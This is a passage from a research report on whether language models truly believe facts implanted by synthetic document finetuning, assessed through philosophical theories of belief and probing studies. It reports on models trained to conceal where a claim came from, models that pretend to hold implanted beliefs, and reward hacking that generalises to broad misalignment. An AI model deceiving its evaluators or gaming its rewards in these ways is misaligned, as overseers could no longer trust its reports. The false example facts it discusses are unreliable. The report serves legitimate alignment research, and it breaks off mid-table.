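Sutradhar and Roger trained a model to accept whatever fact appears in a marked slot of its prompt. It came close to SDF on causal questions and Fermi estimates for three of the four classes. It was weaker when the user asked whether it was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed. It was also weaker on questions that assumed the true version, where answering in line with the implanted fact required contradicting the user.

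Facts from after the knowledge cutoff, which are among the easiest to implant by SDF, were the exception on the generality tests. The model had no other knowledge of these events, so it tended to credit the prompt. The same fact can therefore produce different gaps in the profile depending on how researchers implant it.

Testing robustness doesn't always reveal pretence. Slocum and colleagues told a model to pretend, and its score fell sharply when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. But the model pretending about honey withstood a similar warning.

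### How many dispositions are enough

According to Schwitzgebel, how closely someone must match the stereotype for a belief, and in which respects, depends on why we are asking. He gives the example of a child who has learned for a test that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 but isn't sure who the Pilgrims were. We can say that she believes it if we want to predict her mark in a quiz on dates, but we might not say so for other purposes.

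This may frustrate an evaluator who has to decide whether an implantation worked. Schwitzgebel would reply that a sharper criterion would be inaccurate, because belief is often partial. The effect of SDF on models supports him, since the dispositions did not all appear with the same number of training documents. Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents, and the models typically began to favour the implanted fact between 2,000 and 10,000. With 10,000 documents they already scored high on direct questions about subtle facts and facts from before the cutoff, but with more documents their scores kept rising on egregious facts and on the test that shows the model both the true and the implanted account.

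A more serious difficulty is that the usual tests may miss something important. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its training tasks are scored instead of doing them properly. Models that learn to do this can become misaligned much more broadly. Telling a model during that training that reward hacking is acceptable prevents the wider misalignment. Jose and Stastny asked whether synthetic documents with the same message could prevent it in advance.

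The documents worked by ordinary behavioural standards, since the models described reward hacking favourably and were more approving when they produced it themselves. But they still became strongly misaligned after learning to hack rewards. Jose and Stastny found that SDF could steer later learning predictably when it added a new association, but had trouble overriding an existing one, such as the link between reward hacking and misbehaviour.

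How a model changes under later training is also a disposition, so it belongs in the stereotype. Schwitzgebel's cognitive dispositions include a readiness to acquire new desires and habits that fit the belief. A model that really believed reward hacking was acceptable should have been able to learn it without also learning to behave badly elsewhere. The case isn't quite typical, because "reward hacking is acceptable" is a value judgement, and Slocum and colleagues tested only factual claims. But it shows that a model can answer as a believer would and still lack a disposition that matters for safety. That gap may be harmless in a honeypot that lasts a few minutes, but it could determine whether the implanted fact works as intended in a model that will go through more training.

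### Who fixes the stereotype

In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, Schwitzgebel describes the stereotypes as typically grounded in folk psychology, the everyday understanding we use to explain one another. But folk psychology offers little guidance on how a believer should respond to a system prompt, or to learning that someone has recently altered its weights.

In practice, researchers decide whether an implanted fact counts as a belief. Slocum and colleagues chose the tests, and their instructions to the judge determined whether a model that leaves the fact out counts as disbelieving it. Other researchers could reasonably have chosen differently, so the same fact could count as a belief in one study but not in another.

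A dispositionalist can reply that the model itself provides a better standard. Slocum and colleagues define belief depth by how similarly a model treats an implanted fact and one it learned in ordinary pretraining. Evaluators can give the model the same warning about finetuning for a true fact it learned in pretraining, and use its reaction as the standard instead of deciding in advance how a believer should react. For example, the original model's responses about baking cakes at 350°F provide the stereotype for believing that cakes bake at 450°F.

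The evaluator still has to choose which true facts to use for the comparison. A model's belief in an election result may be less stable than its belief in the boiling point of water. The comparison is fairest when the implanted fact and the true one are equally specific and appear about equally often in the model's training data. Researchers could measure some of this before they implant anything.

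### Giving up a belief under argument

A model scores better on the debate test if it doesn't change its mind. But people who give up a belief because of a good argument did believe it until then, and we would think less of them as believers if no argument could persuade them.

Models also give up ordinary knowledge. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (*Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, 2026) challenged eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026 on five claims, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that the Earth is round. Each conversation lasted 20 turns. The user appealed to friendship, raised general doubts about the model's knowledge, and exploited the model's earlier concessions, but offered no evidence about the claim itself.

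All the models in the first group eventually endorsed a false claim or suspended judgement about the true one, typically after three to eight turns. Some of the newer models resisted the appeals to friendship but gave way to the argument that their confidence only reflects patterns in their training data. Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving way if it did so in even one of five runs, so these results show that models can give way but not how often they do.

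They conclude that none of the five claims is a core belief for these models, one that a believer protects because so much else depends on it. They leave open whether the models believe the claims in a weaker sense. If the models do, the debate test needs the same comparison with true statements that Sturgeon and colleagues made for their characters.

Slocum and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind using evidence instead of argument. They made it appear that the SDF model had searched the web and found a full account of the true version, and its belief in the implanted fact fell substantially. But when the original model appeared to find a full account of the false version, its belief in the truth fell to a similar degree for most classes of fact. The SDF model's drop therefore doesn't count against calling the implanted fact a belief, though it is a weakness in practice, since an agent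 with web access may come across the truth.

The quality of the argument also matters. In the published debate about Kansas, Claude argued that a margin of 52% to 48% was too narrow to have brought in an immediate ban on abortion. This is a poor argument, since an amendment that passes narrowly still passes, and the model was right not to be persuaded by it. There are much better arguments against the cubic law of gravity. This may be part of why the models did worse on egregious facts, since a reasonable believer should find better arguments harder to resist.

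For a dispositionalist, the stereotype of a belief includes keeping it when someone merely expresses doubt and revising it when there is good evidence against it. The warning about finetuning was enough for the prompted model to give the real result, even though the warning contained no evidence about the Kansas vote. The model was therefore not changing its mind as a believer would. A model that gave up the implanted fact only after seeing the official count would fit this part of the stereotype.

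A person who loses an argument may drop the belief, but a model that retracts an implanted fact under pressure will give the same answer to the next user who asks about Kansas, because its weights don't change during a conversation. The model is still disposed both to assert the fact and to retract it under pressure, and a full description of its profile has to include both.

### The same dispositions from different causes

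Some philosophers object that dispositionalism describes the symptoms of belief and leaves out the belief itself. Schwitzgebel accepts the word "superficial" for his account because it identifies a belief with surface patterns. Moore (2023) explains in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* that deep accounts identify a belief with whatever produces those patterns. On a deep account, a model that had learned to pretend in every situation could lack the belief despite showing the right patterns, because pretence would be producing them.

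Schwitzgebel holds that once we know all of someone's dispositions, there is no further question about what they really believe. Someone who is only pretending to believe something should differ from a real believer in at least one disposition, for instance in what they think privately.

Schwitzgebel also appeals to inner life in the reverse case. The philosopher Galen Strawson imagined "weather watchers", creatures that have beliefs about the weather but can't act on them. Schwitzgebel counts them as believers because they still have the right thoughts and experiences.

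For a language model, setting experience aside removes part of this answer and leaves the model's cognitive dispositions. The most accessible evidence of those is its written reasoning, but training can shape that too. Sutradhar and Roger rewarded their model for not naming the prompt as its source in either its written reasoning or its answers. If a model's reasoning and answers both fitted the implanted fact in every possible circumstance, a narrow dispositionalist would have to say that the model believed the fact, however it had been trained.

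## Belief as the best interpretation of the model's behaviour

If a model writes a recipe that calls for 450°F, we can infer what it believes only if we already know what it wants. Usually we don't, because its behaviour is also our main evidence of its desires. Interpretationism, developed mainly by the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, therefore attributes beliefs and desires together. On this view, a system has the beliefs and desires that are part of the best account of all its behaviour, assuming it is roughly rational.

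### Davidson's interpreter

In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Davidson asks how someone could understand a speaker without knowing any of their language. As Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, the interpreter first has to find out which sentences the speaker holds true, and in what circumstances. But whether someone holds a sentence true depends on what it means and what the person believes. If a speaker says "Es regnet" on a dry day, the words may not mean that it is raining, or the speaker may be wrong about the weather.

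Davidson's solution is the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about the surroundings, works out meanings on that basis, and attributes an error only when doing so makes better sense of everything else. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* explains that correct attribution of beliefs therefore depends on norms of coherence and rationality. We can't first list someone's beliefs and then check whether they are rational, because we have to assume rationality to draw up the list.

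Training may likewise have changed what the cake model means by "°F" rather than what it believes about cakes. If the model still converts 450°F to 232°C and gives 212°F as the boiling point of water, it means the same thing by "°F" as before, so training must have changed its beliefs or its desires.

Charity applies to a model's beliefs as a whole, so it leaves room for individual false beliefs, and most implanted facts are false. A model that is right about ovens, flour and the Fahrenheit scale can be wrong about the temperature for baking a cake, and we can tell that the mistake is about cakes only because the model is right about so much else. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett suggests starting from the beliefs that a system ought to have, given its situation and what it has had the chance to learn. A model trained on 40,000 documents in which professional bakers use 450°F ought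 in this sense to believe them, although its history also includes the web text from its pretraining, which gives 350°F.

### Dennett's patterns

For Dennett, the point of attributing beliefs is to predict behaviour. In *Intentional Systems* (1971) he considers systems whose behaviour people can sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. The usual example is a chess computer. Calculating its next move from the state of its circuits is impractical, but anyone who knows chess can make a good guess by assuming that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are.

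Treating belief as an interpretation of behaviour makes it sound like a convenient fiction. Dennett's *True Believers* describes a realist, who thinks that having a belief is like having a virus, an internal fact about which observers can only make educated guesses, and an interpretationist, who thinks that it is more like having style or talent. Dennett wants a position in between, and *Real Patterns* (1991) sets it out using pictures made of 900 black and white dots. The same program printed each picture as a row of black bars with some amount of random noise. Describing the bars and then listing the exceptions can take less space than listing every dot. On Dennett's definition, a pattern is really there if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if nobody ever finds that description. In the noisiest picture, there are so many exceptions to list that describing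 the bars saves no space, so the pattern is no longer there.

For a language model, the full list would contain every possible prompt with the model's answers to it. "It believes that cakes bake at 450°F and wants to help" is a very short description that lets us predict many of those answers, including ones about recipes, oven software and repair costs. Each answer that doesn't fit has to be added as an exception, which makes the description longer. On this view, an implanted fact is a belief as long as attributing it to the model shortens the description by more than the exceptions lengthen it.

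Two observers can find different patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on what comes next. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts a high error rate, while Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise. Brown makes fewer mistakes but has to work harder for each prediction. Both can get rich, and Dennett doesn't think either has to be wrong.

Jones would say that the gravity model believes the inverse cube law but makes some errors. Brown would add that the errors come when the model has to criticise a text or compare the two laws. Brown's description is only one clause longer and predicts much better, so an evaluator has good reason to prefer it. But Jones's may be enough for someone who only wants to know how the model will solve physics problems.

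### Beliefs and desires as a package

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes a version of interpretationism that Goldstein and Lederman wrote with chatbots in mind in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). On this version, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. This requires nothing of the system's internal workings. *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) applies the same view to models that make up new names for new things, behaviour that is easy to explain if the models have beliefs and intentions. Lederman and Mahowald stress that very simple creatures could have such attitudes on this view, and that it doesn't presuppose consciousness or intelligence.

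A simple attribution of belief can predict behaviour without showing that the belief exists, since we could also predict a thermometer's reading by saying that it believes the room is warm and wants to report this. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe the usual reply, that the attribution counts only if it explains the behaviour better than treating the thing as a physical object or an artefact would. A thermometer fails this test because the expansion of its mercury explains the reading just as well.

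Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think interpretationism and dispositionalism without experience differ mainly in emphasis, since both look only at how a system would act. Stalnaker's dispositionalism, like interpretationism, also defines belief and desire in terms of each other. Interpretationism differs more clearly from Schwitzgebel's view, which gives each belief its own stereotype, so an evaluator need only compare the cake model with the stereotype for believing in 450°F. An interpretationist also has to say what the model wants, and those desires have to make sense of its behaviour on other subjects too. If the model seems to want to help its users everywhere else, the claim that it wants to mislead bakers needs special support.

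It is an open question whether models have desires stable enough for this. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think the answer depends on whether a model's outputs are consistent enough to be best explained as promoting goals. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. But evaluators of implanted facts mostly need to know whether the model is trying to give the user a correct answer, which requires less than a full account of its psychology.

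### A test with one degree of belief

Smolin and Wilder turned the interpretationist idea into a statistical test. If a model has a belief about a subject, a single number representing its degree of belief should be enough to predict its answers to many different questions about that subject.

They used three domains with 500 cases each, and every case came with an uncertain yes-or-no question:

- **Medicine.** Does a patient with this profile have chronic kidney disease?
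- **Werewolf.** In this party game, where players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, is a particular player one?
- **Forecasting.** In this social science experiment, was the average result higher in condition A than in condition B?

For each case, the models answered 16 prompts. In three, they stated how likely a "yes" was, as a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". In the other 13, they made a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of these 13 came in matched sets of three. One set might contain an instruction to screen if the probability of disease is at least 20%, a bet that wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 if not, and a statement that missing a case is four times as bad as screening a healthy patient. An agent that simply maximises its expected score should switch from no to yes at 20% in all three.

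The statistical model gives each case a hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, the degree of belief that the answer is yes. For each prompt *j* that asks for a decision, the probability of a yes depends on *z* as follows:

logit Pr(*a*ⱼ = 1 | *z*) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(*z*), with βⱼ > 0

Here *a*ⱼ = 1 means that the model said yes, and logit(*p*) is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which maps probabilities onto the whole number line. The intercept αⱼ determines how readily the model says yes to that prompt, and the slope βⱼ determines how sharply its answers depend on the belief. A yes and a no are equally likely when logit(*z*) = −αⱼ/βⱼ. If αⱼ and βⱼ are both 2, for example, this happens when *z* is about 0.27, and the model says yes 8% of the time when *z* is 0.1 and 88% when it is 0.5. Everything else is independent noise, so *z* has to account for whatever the answers to different prompts have in common.

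Smolin and Wilder estimated the intercepts and slopes on one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred *z* from the three probability reports and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, while weaker models scored much lower.

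For the best models, predictions stayed accurate on a type of prompt that the statistical model had never seen, such as bets when it had learned only from thresholds and costs. They also stayed accurate in a new domain. Interpretationists should want such predictions, because a flexible enough account can be made to fit any behaviour afterwards. *Grokking the intentional stance*, a LessWrong forum post summarising Dennett's ideas, likewise suggests requiring an interpretation to hold up in unfamiliar situations.

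### What the restriction to monotone responses rules out

Without the requirement that βⱼ be positive and the simple form of the equation, any behaviour would pass the test. A single real number has endless decimal places, enough to store a separate answer to every prompt, so some function of that number could reproduce any behaviour. The two restrictions ensure that a higher *z* always makes a yes more likely, whatever the prompt.

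This rules out a model that would screen patients at low and high risk but not those in between. It also rules out a model that assigns one patient a higher probability of illness than another but is more likely to screen the other.

A model that refuses a bet until it is 60% confident, when 20% should be enough, still meets the restriction as long as it does so consistently. The weaker models often set a higher threshold for bets than for equivalent decisions worded differently. Smolin and Wilder conclude that such models may have degrees of belief without handling them as probabilities. Of the three models whose thresholds they show in detail, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the stated thresholds and the small Gemma 3 4B was furthest off. Qwen3-32B, which Slocum and colleagues used for their experiments on longer reasoning, was between them.

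The test also does not check one belief against another. Each case has its own *z*, so a model could pass even if it gave absurd combinations of answers about related cases.

Smolin and Wilder also tried giving each case two hidden numbers, which hardly improved the predictions. That result may not carry over to implanted facts. Their prompts supplied the evidence for each case and never required the model to criticise or defend a claim, and those are the tasks on which implanted facts tend to fail.

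### Extending the test to implanted facts

Smolin and Wilder did not study implanted facts, so the following extension is this report's own proposal. Its numbers are invented. Each case is now an implanted fact, and a "yes" is an answer that affirms the fact.

Suppose a model affirms a fact in 95% of recall prompts, which ask about it directly, and in 10% of critique prompts, which ask what is wrong with a text that asserts it. The evaluator uses equal numbers of each. We can score a description of the model's behaviour by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the model's actual answer. Log loss is measured in nats, and lower is better. A description that assigns the same probability of affirming the fact for every prompt scores best when that probability is the average, 0.525.

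| Description | Average log loss per answer |
|---|---|
| One shared probability, 0.525 | −(0.525 ln 0.525 + 0.475 ln 0.475) ≈ 0.69 |
| One probability per context, 0.95 and 0.10 | (0.20 + 0.33) / 2 ≈ 0.26 |

Treating every answer as a coin toss would also give a loss of 0.69, so the single probability is almost useless as a description. Distinguishing the two contexts removes more than half of that loss, which means most of what looked like noise was a pattern in Dennett's sense.

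The model may still have a single degree of belief. Smolin and Wilder's equation gives each prompt its own intercept, and for a single fact the intercepts can account for the whole gap. If *z* is 0.5, its logit is 0, so intercepts of 2.94 for recall and −2.20 for critique yield 95% and 10%. The model would then believe the fact to a middling degree and apply a stricter standard when critiquing.

An evaluator therefore needs to test many facts. The intercepts can make the model affirm every fact less often under critique, but they can't change how the facts rank. If one number per fact is enough, the facts that the model affirms most often in recall should also be the ones it affirms most often under critique.

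| Implanted fact | Affirmed in recall | Affirmed in critique, same order | Affirmed in critique, order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 40% | 10% |
| B | 60% | 10% | 40% |

One number per fact fits perfectly if the two facts rank in the same order under recall and critique, but no monotone equation can fit both kinds of prompt if the order is reversed. The best fit then matches the recall answers and predicts 25% for both facts under critique, giving an average log loss of 0.56 nats per critique answer, compared with 0.50 for the true rates. A second number per fact removes the difference. It might represent how false the claim looks on inspection, which could matter a lot in critique and hardly at all in recall.

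Adding a second degree of belief never worsens the fit on the data used to estimate it, so the comparison has to use answers held back from the fitting. The evaluator could write several recall prompts and several critique prompts, then try to predict the answers to one critique prompt from the answers to the others. If the other critique prompts predict those answers much better than the recall prompts do, one degree of belief isn't enough. The evaluator should run the same comparison on true facts from pretraining, because answers to critique prompts may depend on something besides belief for those facts too.

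The 24 facts in Slocum and colleagues' main experiments are probably too few for this. Matching Smolin and Wilder's 500 cases would cost about $40,000 in documents alone, at $80 per fact. A cheaper alternative is to fix the thresholds in advance. Smolin and Wilder did this in their tests on new types of prompt, where α and β are the same for every prompt and the only difference is the threshold τⱼ that the prompt states:

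logit Pr(*a*ⱼ = 1 | *z*) = α + β · [logit(*z*) − logit(τⱼ)]

An evaluator could offer the model bets on 450°F at the same odds during a recall task and during a critique. A single degree of belief would predict the same acceptance rate in both, with no separate intercept for each task to account for a difference. This test would work even for one fact.

Beliefs can also change while a model reasons. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. A critique prompt invites more reasoning about whether the claim is true, so the model's degree of belief may change as it responds. Offering the bet both before and after the reasoning would help show whether it does.

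Existing results fit a single degree of belief better than one might expect. Wang and colleagues found that scores fell steadily as the implanted fact became less plausible when the model compared two accounts, but stayed high on direct questions. A single degree of belief could produce this pattern if the model applied a stricter threshold to comparisons. It is still hard to see why a rational agent would do that, since both kinds of question ask which version is true.

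### What else should change?

The assumption of rationality also concerns how beliefs fit together. A rational agent that accepts a new fact should revise the beliefs that depend on it, but when the fact is false, it is often unclear what those revisions should be.

The inverse cube law shows how far the revisions could reach. For a planet on a circular orbit, an inverse square law makes the length of the year proportional to the distance from the Sun to the power 1.5, and an inverse cube law makes it proportional to the square of the distance. Mars is 1.524 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. If the Earth's year is held fixed, the true law gives Mars a year of 1.88 Earth years, matching observation, and the false law gives 2.32. Under the false law, circular orbits would also be unstable, and a slight disturbance would send a planet inwards or away. An agent that accepted the false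 law would have to give up the observed length of the Martian year, Mars's distance from the Sun, the mechanics used in the calculation, or the idea that gravity alone holds planets in orbit, and the law itself doesn't determine which.

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) discusses twelve problems of this kind. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it could conclude that both are American, that both are Canadian, or that both come from somewhere else, and philosophers have no agreed way to choose. With a more radical change, such as the Moon being made of cheese, it is even harder to decide what else would be true, including whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and whether someone passed it off as rock. Two agents with different prior beliefs may also rationally draw different conclusions from the same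 news, so an evaluator would need to know the model's other beliefs before calling its conclusions irrational.

Hase and colleagues generated text about a small artificial world of people and things from the database Wikidata, in which some properties made others more likely. For example, where someone studied affected their likely occupation. They trained a small language model from scratch on this text and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. A Bayesian model updates probabilities by the rules of probability theory, so it gave them a clear standard for exactly how much each belief should change after an edit.

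One test edited a model to change its answer about where a woman named Grace Stone Coates had studied. Her most likely occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician. The edited model gave the new place of study but not the new occupation, and it didn't accept the statement that the new sentence "is true". Across all the edits that should have changed a related answer, the model gave the right new answer only 1% of the time.

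An interpreter would struggle to call the result of such an edit a belief, because the model draws so few conclusions from it. But that model had only 83 million parameters, and each edit trained it briefly on a single sentence. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) uses thousands of documents based on a universe context, which specifies which of the possible worlds is meant, so the evaluator at least knows which conclusions to expect.

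When the documents state the consequences of an implanted fact, a model can pass the test by repeating them without inferring anything. To find out whether the model uses the fact as a premise, an evaluator should ask about consequences that the universe context determines but the documents never mention. The length of the Martian year would be a suitable question if the universe context kept the Earth's year and ordinary mechanics and the documents left out Mars.

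How much revision to expect is a matter of judgement. Hase and colleagues point out that an agent shouldn't neglect its other goals to make its beliefs coherent. People rarely follow up every implication of what they learn, and we don't conclude that they never learned it. So although the SDF models usually kept an implanted fact along with a known fact that contradicted it, this isn't strong evidence that they didn't believe the implanted fact. The evidence would be stronger if a model kept its original answer on every related question, because attributing the belief to it would then predict nothing beyond the implanted sentence.

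### Belief or playing along?

The main alternative to saying that the model believes an implanted claim is that it knows the claim is false and wants to play along. Smolin and Wilder's test can't distinguish these explanations by itself, because the answers of a model that pretended consistently would also depend on a single number, which would measure how true the claim is in the story the model was playing along with.

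The interpretation that the model believes the implanted fact and the interpretation that it is only playing along predict different behaviour in two kinds of cases. In the first, playing along conflicts with something else the model is thought to want. In the second, the desire to play along should also affect what the model does on other subjects.

| Situation | It believes the fact and wants to help | It knows the fact is false and wants to play along |
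|---|---|---|
| The user says that any game is over and asks for the plain truth | It repeats the implanted fact | It gives the true version |
| A task succeeds only with the true version | It uses the implanted fact and, when the task fails, looks for the mistake elsewhere | It uses the true version, or accepts failure to keep up the fiction |
| The user states a new falsehood on another subject | It corrects the user as often as the original model does | It goes along more often than the original model does |
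| A task depends on the fact without mentioning it | It uses the fact | It may use the true version, since nothing calls for the fiction |

The second row comes closest to how we catch human pretenders. In a note on Davidson in *Rambling thoughts on rambling topics*, Stokhof (2001) remarks that even someone who lies all the time can be found out, because what we say is linked to what we do. Most of what a chat model does is talk, so an interpreter has less evidence. A model that can run code provides more. Suppose it is asked for a program that must reproduce the observed positions of Mars. If it believed the cubic law, it would use that law in the program, get a bad fit and start checking the data or the rest of the code. If it were pretending and wanted the program to work, it would use the inverse square law from the start.

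The third row depends on the holism of the interpretationist view, which implies that a desire to play along should affect more than the model's answers about cakes. If the SDF model corrects a user who says that honey spoils quickly as reliably as the original model does, defenders of the rival account have to say that the model wants to play along about cakes only. Each such restriction makes their account longer and less useful. Dennett holds that an interpretation has failed if its defender has to claim, for example, that a woman thought the bullets in a gun were chocolates wrapped in foil, and then has to invent a reason why she thought so.

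Evidence from such situations adds up quickly. Suppose that after the user calls off any game, the model would stand by the fact in 90% of its answers if it believed it, and in 20% if it were pretending. Each answer in which it stands by the fact then multiplies the odds in favour of belief by 4.5, and each answer in which it abandons the fact divides them by 8. These figures are again invented, and real ones would be hard to justify because "wants to play along" can mean many things. A model that wants to go along with what the current user seems to expect should stop when the user calls off the game, but one that wants to obey an earlier instruction never to stop pretending may carry on.

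For most implanted facts, Slocum and colleagues' tests of generality and robustness support interpreting the model as believing the fact. A model that was only pretending could have given the same answers as the SDF models, but it would have needed a remarkably thorough desire to pretend. The model instructed to pretend about honey had such a desire, and the instruction explains why. An interpreter has no comparable reason to attribute that desire to an ordinary SDF model.

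The gravity model is a harder case. It used the cubic law in exercises and rejected it under criticism, as we would expect of a physics student who accepts a problem's premise for the sake of an answer. But the law also affected the model's estimates about planets around other stars, where no exercise had stated it. A third possibility is that the model draws on different information in different contexts without pretending. An evaluator could distinguish this from playing along by telling the model, in the middle of a physics problem, to use only the law that holds in the real world. A model that was playing along should switch to the inverse square law, whereas one that has only the cubic law available in that context should keep using it.

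Interpretationists, like narrow dispositionalists, would say that a model believes an implanted fact if it would act as though the fact were true in every possible circumstance. Attributing the belief to the model would predict its behaviour just as well as supposing that it secretly knows the truth, and would require one fewer assumption.

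## What the model's internal states add

An evaluator sees only a limited set of answers, and a model that believes an implanted fact may give the same ones as a model that is pretending to, as in the honey experiment. Training can also remove the usual signs of pretence. Sutradhar and Roger, who rewarded their model for not naming its prompt, don't think behaviour alone can settle whether such a model believes what it asserts. They and several other groups have therefore looked at their models' activations as well.

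Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give another reason to examine a model's internal states. We can find out which of two events a person thinks more likely by letting them choose which one would win them a dollar, but a language model can't collect the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would want to. However, researchers can read and change any weight or activation in a model, which nobody can do with a person's brain. Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs. Their behaviour is less limited now that they use tools and run code, but researchers can still examine their internal states just as well.

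They propose looking for an internal representation of truth, meaning some way the model tags a sentence as true or false and then uses that tag when generating text.

### Four conditions on a belief-like representation

The usual instrument is a probe. For each statement, it takes the activations at one layer as a vector **a** and computes

*p* = σ(**w** · **a** + *b*)

where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Researchers fit **w** and *b* on statements whose truth they know, so that *p* is high for the true ones and low for the false ones. The vector **w** is then a candidate for the direction in which the model's activations differ between truth and falsehood.

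Suppose such a probe classifies "cakes bake at 450°F" as true. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions, each a matter of degree, for treating what the probe has found as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy means that the representation should be right about things the model ought to know, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs so well. The condition applies to a well-chosen set of statements as a whole, so one implanted fact can be false without violating it, much as Davidson's principle of charity leaves room for individual errors. If the probe gets capitals and boiling points right, an evaluator has some reason to attribute an error about cakes to the model rather than the probe. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones. They decided that reasonableness was too hard to test, but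 thought it might suit models trained on synthetic data, such as the cake model.

High accuracy isn't enough to show that a probe detects truth, because in any usable set of test statements, truth correlates with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. In earlier work, the same two philosophers re-examined a probe that had scored over 80% on common facts. Its data contained no negated sentences, and when they added some, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. SDF makes this kind of error more likely, since its documents make "450°F" familiar in sentences about cakes. A probe that had learned to detect familiarity might classify both "cakes bake at 450°F" and "cakes do not bake at 450°F" as true.

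The coherence condition rules this out by requiring that a sentence and its negation get opposite verdicts, that paraphrases get the same verdict, and that the representation also work for combinations of sentences. In the cake case, 232°C should be marked true along with 450°F, 350°F should be marked false, and "cakes bake at 450°F and Paris is in France" should be marked true. However, Herrmann and Levinstein point out that truth in a particular imagined world also obeys the rules of logic. A model that only tracked what is true in the universe context could therefore meet the condition.

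Uniformity requires the same representation, read in the same way, across different subjects. To test an implanted fact about cakes, the evaluator should therefore train the probe on unrelated material and apply it unchanged. A probe fitted only to the cake statements would have thousands of dimensions to work with, and could probably find a direction that gave whatever answer the evaluator expected. Herrmann and Levinstein adopt this condition partly for convenience, since a representation that changed with every subject would be of little use to anyone trying to read it. They also acknowledge evidence against it. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction of truth could differ even between positive and negated sentences about cities.

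The last condition, use, is that the model relies on the representation when it produces its output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends an umbrella when asked what to take out in the rain, but recommends a newspaper after researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. This change would be evidence that the representation was guiding the advice.

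The same intervention could help separate belief from pretence. If the cake model believes the implanted fact, pushing its representation of "cakes bake at 450°F" towards falsehood while it writes a recipe should change the temperature it gives. If the model is pretending, the representation should already be on the false side, and pushing it towards truth should make little difference, because the model writes 450°F for the sake of the fiction. These predictions are uncertain because what a model does with a belief depends on its goals, and nobody has a full account of how models combine the two. Still, intervening is a better test than only reading the representation, which is all the experiments below do.

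### Belief and supposition

A model can represent a claim without believing it. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) distinguishes finding out which concepts are active in a system from finding out its propositional attitudes, such as believing, wanting or supposing something to be the case. Someone who supposes that it is raining, in order to work out what would follow, represents the same thing as someone who believes it. Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's attitudes. An entry for a chess program might record that the program judges, with 80% confidence, that a certain move wins.

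He thinks current methods are some way from this. To use probes, researchers must already know which statements are true, and they can usually test only one prepared question at a time. Probes also mainly show what information the activations carry, and only interventions show how the system uses it. For implanted facts, the difference between believing and supposing matters most, because a model that supposed the cubic law was true only while solving a physics problem might represent it much like a model that believed it.

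### What standard truth probes show

Slocum and colleagues trained probes on layer 35 of Llama 3.3 70B, using 200 true and false statements built from DBpedia14, a dataset that sorts real things into categories. Each statement described something, such as a Colombian airline, offered two categories, and ended with a right or wrong choice between them. The researchers then applied the probes to multiple-choice questions on the implanted facts, once with the true answer filled in and once with the false one. They counted a success only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false.

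The reversal was common for facts implanted by SDF in every class except the egregious one. This is some evidence of uniformity, because the probes were trained on statements about companies, plants and artists. That both verdicts reversed together also shows a modest form of coherence. The result was less clear when the claims were written as ordinary conversation. Even the original model then often appeared to accept the false versions, so the probes may have worked badly on that format.

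But the probes gave much the same result for facts in the system prompt, and prompted models drop those facts when challenged. The probes may detect what counts as true in the current context, which a convincing prompt can change. Or they may detect the answer the model predicts will come next, since they read the activations at the letter of the chosen option. A model that was pretending would presumably predict the letter that fitted the pretence. Either way, a "true" result from a standard probe doesn't show whether the model will keep asserting the fact when challenged.

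When Slocum and colleagues added the warning that the model had just been finetuned on something false, the probes' outputs moved back towards the truth much more for prompted facts than for SDF facts. The activations changed along with the answers, so in this case the probes mostly confirmed the behavioural results.

### Probes on models that play a character

Sturgeon and colleagues applied truth probes to models that they had trained to play historical characters, which is closer to a direct test of pretence. They put the probe's scores on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones:

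calibrated score = (*s* − *m*_false) / (*m*_true − *m*_false)

Here *s* is the raw score and the two *m*'s are the averages. Finetuning can rotate the direction that represents truth in a model's activations, so they trained a new probe for each finetuned model.

For comparison, the study included a model with emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow from training on a narrow set of bad examples. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B. The first column of figures shows how much training raised the probe score for the relevant false claims.

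| Training | Rise in probe score | Model defends the claim | Model reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
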